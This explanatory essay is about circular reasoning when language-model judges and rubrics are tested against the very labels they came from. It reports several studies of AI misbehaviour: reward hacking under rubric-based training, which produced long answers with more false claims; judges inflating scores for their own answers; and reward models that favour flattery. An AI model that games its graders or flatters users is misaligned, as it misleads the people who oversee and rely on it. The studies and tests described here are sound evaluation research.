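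Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a similar error in brain research, where some analyses use circular reasoning to present existing knowledge as new. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade, and recommends testing each claimed discovery against a benchmark model that already contains the known facts. The support company could use the single criterion "the user thanks the chatbot" as its benchmark. If the full rubric predicts clicks no better than that criterion does, the company has learned very little about its chatbot.

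Agreement is also uninformative if the labellers were already following a similar rubric. Suppose the company's annotators work from a guide that says good answers give concrete steps. Extraction will produce the criterion "gives concrete steps", and the criterion will agree with held-out labels from the same annotators. This agreement shows that the annotators followed their guide, but not that concrete steps help customers.

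Labels can depend on the rubric even when annotators have no written guide. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) warns of a "rubber-stamp effect". In the experiments it cites, people who saw a language model's answer before making their own judgement were much more likely to agree with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. If annotators only check a judge's verdicts, their labels may therefore depend on the judge's rubric. Criteria drift can have the same result if annotators read the draft criteria while grading.

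### Double dipping

Neuroscientists have studied a simpler kind of circularity for longer. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls an analysis circular if its assumptions distort its results. Its main example is "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it.

Researchers tried to work out from brain scans which kind of object a person was looking at and which of two questions they were answering about it. The researchers used all the scans to select small brain regions that responded differently between conditions, and only then divided the scans into a training half and a test half. The analysis identified both the object category and the question with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then replaced the scans with random numbers and got equivalent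 results.

When Kriegeskorte and colleagues kept the test half out of the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the question also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75%. The object-category finding was therefore real but exaggerated, and the finding about the question was an artefact. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis with this error, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They don't conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because the affected analysis was not always central and the distortion may often have been small.

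*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) likewise traces the problem to reusing the same data, and independent data solves it. A new scan has new random noise, which won't match the noise that influenced the selection. Testing a rubric on held-out conversations gives the same protection. But if the same model labels those conversations, the new labels contain the same assumptions as the old ones, so splitting the data doesn't remove the distortion those assumptions cause.

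### One model in several roles

Dietz and colleagues measured what happens when a system and its test use the same language model. They compared two ways of scoring the 60 best entries in a 2024 competition for search systems, one with human relevance labels and one with labels from a language-model tool called Umbrela. The two methods ranked only about 8% of pairs of systems differently.

They then had Umbrela re-sort each system's search results and scored the new results both ways. Disagreement rose to 18% of pairs. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two orderings fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top 20 systems it was only 0.44. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 according to Umbrela, but only 0.68 to 0.72 according to people.

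The re-sorting did improve the results by human standards, so Umbrela was a useful part of a search system, but it couldn't measure how useful it was. Similarly, a company that uses its judge to choose among a chatbot's draft replies may well get better replies, but someone or something else has to measure the improvement.

Judges can also favour answers they wrote themselves. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. If a judge does this for 6% of its own failures and 4% of those by unrelated models, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5.

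On code, eight of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest, at 20, although it judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so a judge can be accurate overall and still be strongly biased. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, which suggests that its high ratio was not only due to a good programmer's mistakes being harder to spot.

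On HealthBench's medical criteria, the two Llama judges were less lenient with their own answers than with those of unrelated models, but other judges inflated their own scores, GPT-5 by more than 4 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B by almost 11. These figures use the majority vote of five models as the reference, because no program can check medical criteria. The bias towards a judge's own answers affected criteria that describe faults more than those that describe strengths. If the support chatbot and the judge are the same model, the judge may therefore be especially lenient on "invents a company policy", where the company most needs it to be strict.

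A judge can also favour a model that merely learned from it. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the original models judge these "students" against one another. For each student, their measure of bias simplifies to

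$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - W_{\text{other}}}{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}$$

where $W_{\text{own}}$ is the student's win rate according to the model that taught it and $W_{\text{other}}$ its win rate according to the rival's teacher. The final score is the average for the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 38%, the score is 24%.

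| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The low scores in the last row show that GPT-4o and Llama gave similar win rates. This would also happen if both preferred the same style, so the scores don't prove that the two were fair. Li and colleagues report that the bias also arises when the judge and the teacher are related but not identical, for example when one is a fine-tuned version of the other or both belong to the same family, and that it is stronger when they are more closely related. Many developers don't disclose what they trained a model on, so a company may be unable to tell whether its chatbot and its judge are related.

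### Training on the rubric

A rubric that fairly measures existing answers can stop doing so once developers train a model to score well on it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the model's reward was the score a training judge gave its answer. A panel of three stronger models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

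With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit all three panel members rejected. For medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of all wrongly credited criteria required two things, and the judge gave credit for meeting only one, which is another reason to limit each criterion to a single idea.

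A better judge solved only part of the problem. When the panel of three judges used the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the model trained with the better judge to the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

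The probable reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding a fault. A longer answer can include more of what the rubrics reward, and these answers became much longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

Another rubric might not have revealed the decline. With the better judge, the trained model's score on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, was still rising at the end of training. HealthBench also gives about three quarters of its weight to things an answer should contain. HealthBench did help to detect the failure of the weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini. With that judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

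The judges that preferred the original model were language models too, and may have penalised long answers more than patients would. The study would have been stronger if physicians had compared the answers. But whichever judgement is right, the same three models reached opposite conclusions with and without the rubrics, so a high rubric score isn't enough to show that the training helped.

### Reasons for either label

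Check Point, a security company, removed the labels from SPUR. It wanted to measure satisfaction with Infinity Copilot, its assistant for security staff, without labelling about 1,000 conversations for each new version. Check Point runs SPUR's extraction prompt twice on every conversation, telling the model once that the conversation was satisfactory and once that it was not. The model often finds reasons both times because, according to the company, most conversations have good and bad elements.

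Suppose an analyst asks how to block an address, asks two further questions and writes "ok, thanks". If the prompt labels the analyst as satisfied, the model can cite the interest in details and the thanks. If the prompt labels the analyst as dissatisfied, the model can cite the repeated questions and the curt ending. Since the model can give a convincing reason for either label, a convincing reason is no evidence that the label is correct.

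In the original method, the labels determine which conversations supply reasons for satisfaction and which for dissatisfaction. Without them, every conversation supplies both. The conversations still contribute topics and wording, but whether a follow-up question counts as a good or bad sign depends only on the model's general ideas about users. If security staff mostly ask follow-up questions after a poor answer, this procedure would not reveal it. Check Point expects the merging step to remove outliers, but removing outliers would not correct a mistaken belief that the model applies to every conversation.

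The resulting rubric could still be good, since a language model has learned a lot about how annoyed people write. Check Point compared a sample of scores with human annotation, which is the right kind of test, and reports "good correlation". It doesn't give the correlation, the size of the sample or whether the annotators had seen the scores. It also doesn't compare the rubric with asking the model directly how satisfied the user was.

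Since then, raising the score has become one of the developers' main goals, and Check Point reports that satisfaction with the assistant has kept improving. If the company measures satisfaction by this score, it is using the same rubric to improve the assistant and to grade it. A short survey of users before and after a major update would be much better evidence.

A company that does have labels could also benefit from the double run, extracting reasons once with the true labels and once with the false ones. A reason that comes up equally often both times probably reflects the model more than the customers.

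### Human labels and GPT-4's labels

Auto-Rubric offers a harder case, because its rubric from GPT-4's ratings did almost as well as its rubric from human preferences. This table shows their average accuracy, along with that of a judging prompt adapted from Arena-Hard, a test of chatbots, which did not come from either set of labels:

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude 4 Sonnet |
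|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 81.84 | 82.47 | 86.33 |
| Arena-Hard prompt | 82.25 | 82.92 | 87.77 |
| Rubric from GPT-4's labels | 84.42 | 85.09 | 88.04 |
| Rubric from human labels | 84.60 | 86.26 | 88.85 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that their method reliably finds criteria that generalise, whatever the source of the labels. For Qwen3-8B, rubrics learned from human labels and from GPT-4's labels do seem equally useful, differing by only 0.18 points. But averaged over the three judges, the rubric from human labels gained 3.0 points over no rubric, compared with 2.3 for the one from GPT-4's labels.

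But the result would probably be much the same if the labels hardly mattered and the rubrics' generic criteria came from what the language model had already learned in training about good answers. GPT-4 was also trained on human preferences, so its ratings are not an independent check.

The Arena-Hard prompt is some evidence against this sceptical reading. It gained only 0.8 points on average, so not every sensible set of instructions does as well as a learned rubric. But it was written for a different test, and a better comparison would be a rubric that the same language model wrote from the prompts and answers with no labels, or with randomly assigned ones. If that rubric also reached about 84% with Qwen3-8B, the gain from learning would have come from the model's prior views. If it stayed near 82%, Xie and colleagues would have a strong case. The published comparisons include neither version,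 so the similarity between the two rubrics can't settle the question.

### When the labeller is the target

The best argument for testing a rubric by its agreement with the labels is that sometimes a team only wants to know what the labeller prefers. For example, a company that wants to forecast next month's thumbs-up clicks should test its rubric on clicks, and an examiner who wants to recover a lost marking scheme should test the reconstruction on marks given under the original.

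OpenAI's Argo is a clear example. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, use it to find out what a reward model has learned from people's preferences. They search for a rubric that makes a judge reproduce the reward model's choices:

$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{reward model}}(y_1 > y_2),\; P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid \text{rubric})\big)\right]$$

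Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the reward model gives the first answer a 0.90 probability of being better and the judge gives it 0.60, the divergence is 0.23. If the judge gives it 0.85, the divergence is only 0.01.

A language model proposes many rubrics, and the judge tries each one on a set of answer pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like those that matched best. Between rounds, the system rewrites the model's instructions to reflect what has worked. Early rubrics for one reward model had many caps and overrides, such as a limit on the score of any answer with an invented citation. Later ones dropped most of these rules and matched held-out choices better.

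Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models. One was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for the first model put relevance and concrete results above accuracy, calling such results "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and replying confidently. The rubric for the experts' model favoured short, direct answers and penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on the first set of preferences could make a chatbot more flattering and agreeable.

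A rubric that agrees closely with the labels can therefore expose a bad labeller by reproducing its mistakes. In a test with web pages, the reward model preferred a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons didn't work. The extracted rubric likewise ranked visual design above whether a page works.

The experts' rubric needs more careful interpretation because it includes refusing unsafe requests and protecting private data, and labellers who know OpenAI's policies may have applied them. If they did, the rubric shows what their reward model rewards but isn't independent support for the policies. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so not every difference between the rubrics reflects taste.

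Agreement was incomplete even for this purpose. Rubrics learned from the ordinary users' reward model agreed with it on about 76% of held-out pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Rubrics learned directly from users' choices agreed with it on about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the gap arises because the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, which is plausible. But both figures measure agreement with the reward model, which favours rubrics learned from it, so the 12-point gap doesn't show that those rubrics describe users better.

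A rubric with 76% agreement may also give the wrong reason for a preference. A reward model makes this easy to check because it can score any number of new answers. The researchers could rewrite an answer in a more confident tone without changing its content and see whether its score rises. They haven't yet tested whether deleting an unwanted criterion and training on the edited rubric removes the behaviour from a chatbot.

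### Tests for circularity

The support company can begin by shuffling the labels of the conversations it builds the rubric from and repeating the whole procedure, including extraction. It then scores the new rubric against held-out labels that it has also shuffled. The rubric should be right about half the time if good and bad labels are equally common. A clearly higher score means that held-out data has leaked into the procedure, as it did with Kriegeskorte and colleagues' random numbers.

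Scoring a rubric learned from shuffled labels against the real held-out labels measures how much the language model contributes by itself. If the original rubric is right 76% of the time and the shuffled-label rubric 73%, the real labels added only about three points. A single shuffle could be a fluke, but the original rubric would beat all 19 rubrics from shuffled labels by chance 1 time in 20. Neither comparison can detect a bias that the held-out labels share with the judge.

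For that, the company can change the judge to a model from another family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps during training. The training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same answers, and the researchers track how many criteria only the training judge accepts. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also takes away the rubric. Two judges from different families scored a document-search system's answers without seeing it. Training with the rubric raised answer quality from 0.743 to 0.755 in one setting and from 0.753 to 0.762 in another. These gains are small, but the system couldn't have produced them just by learning what its training judge accepts.

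Taking away the rubric matters because a new judge that relies on it can't notice a fault that the criteria leave out. Rao and Callison-Burch's tests showed that a judge from another developer can also make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

Labels from people who have seen neither the rubric nor the judge's verdicts are better evidence. These people need the company's policy documents, or they too will believe an invented policy. If the company can afford only to check existing labels, Dietz and colleagues suggest planting some wrong ones to see whether the annotators catch them. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) also uses a second model family to guard against circularity. The company should also look separately at conversations of similar quality, because obvious failures can inflate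 agreement. *DoGMaTiQ* cites a case where the rank correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.89 for 75 search systems but only 0.51 for the best 20.

The company can also compare the rubric with outcomes, for example by counting how many customers return with the same problem within a month. If 30% return after conversations the rubric scores as bad and 12% after those it scores as good, the rubric predicts something that matters to customers. If the figures are 21% and 20%, its agreement with the clicks matters much less. The company should compare similar requests, since customers with difficult problems are more likely to return whatever the chatbot says.

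Finally, the company can edit one feature of a conversation at a time. Replacing the invented 60-day policy with the real one should raise the score. Deleting only the customer's thanks from the original conversation should leave the score unchanged, because the rubric is supposed to measure the answer. The company needs no labels for these tests, since it knows what it changed and which answer is true.
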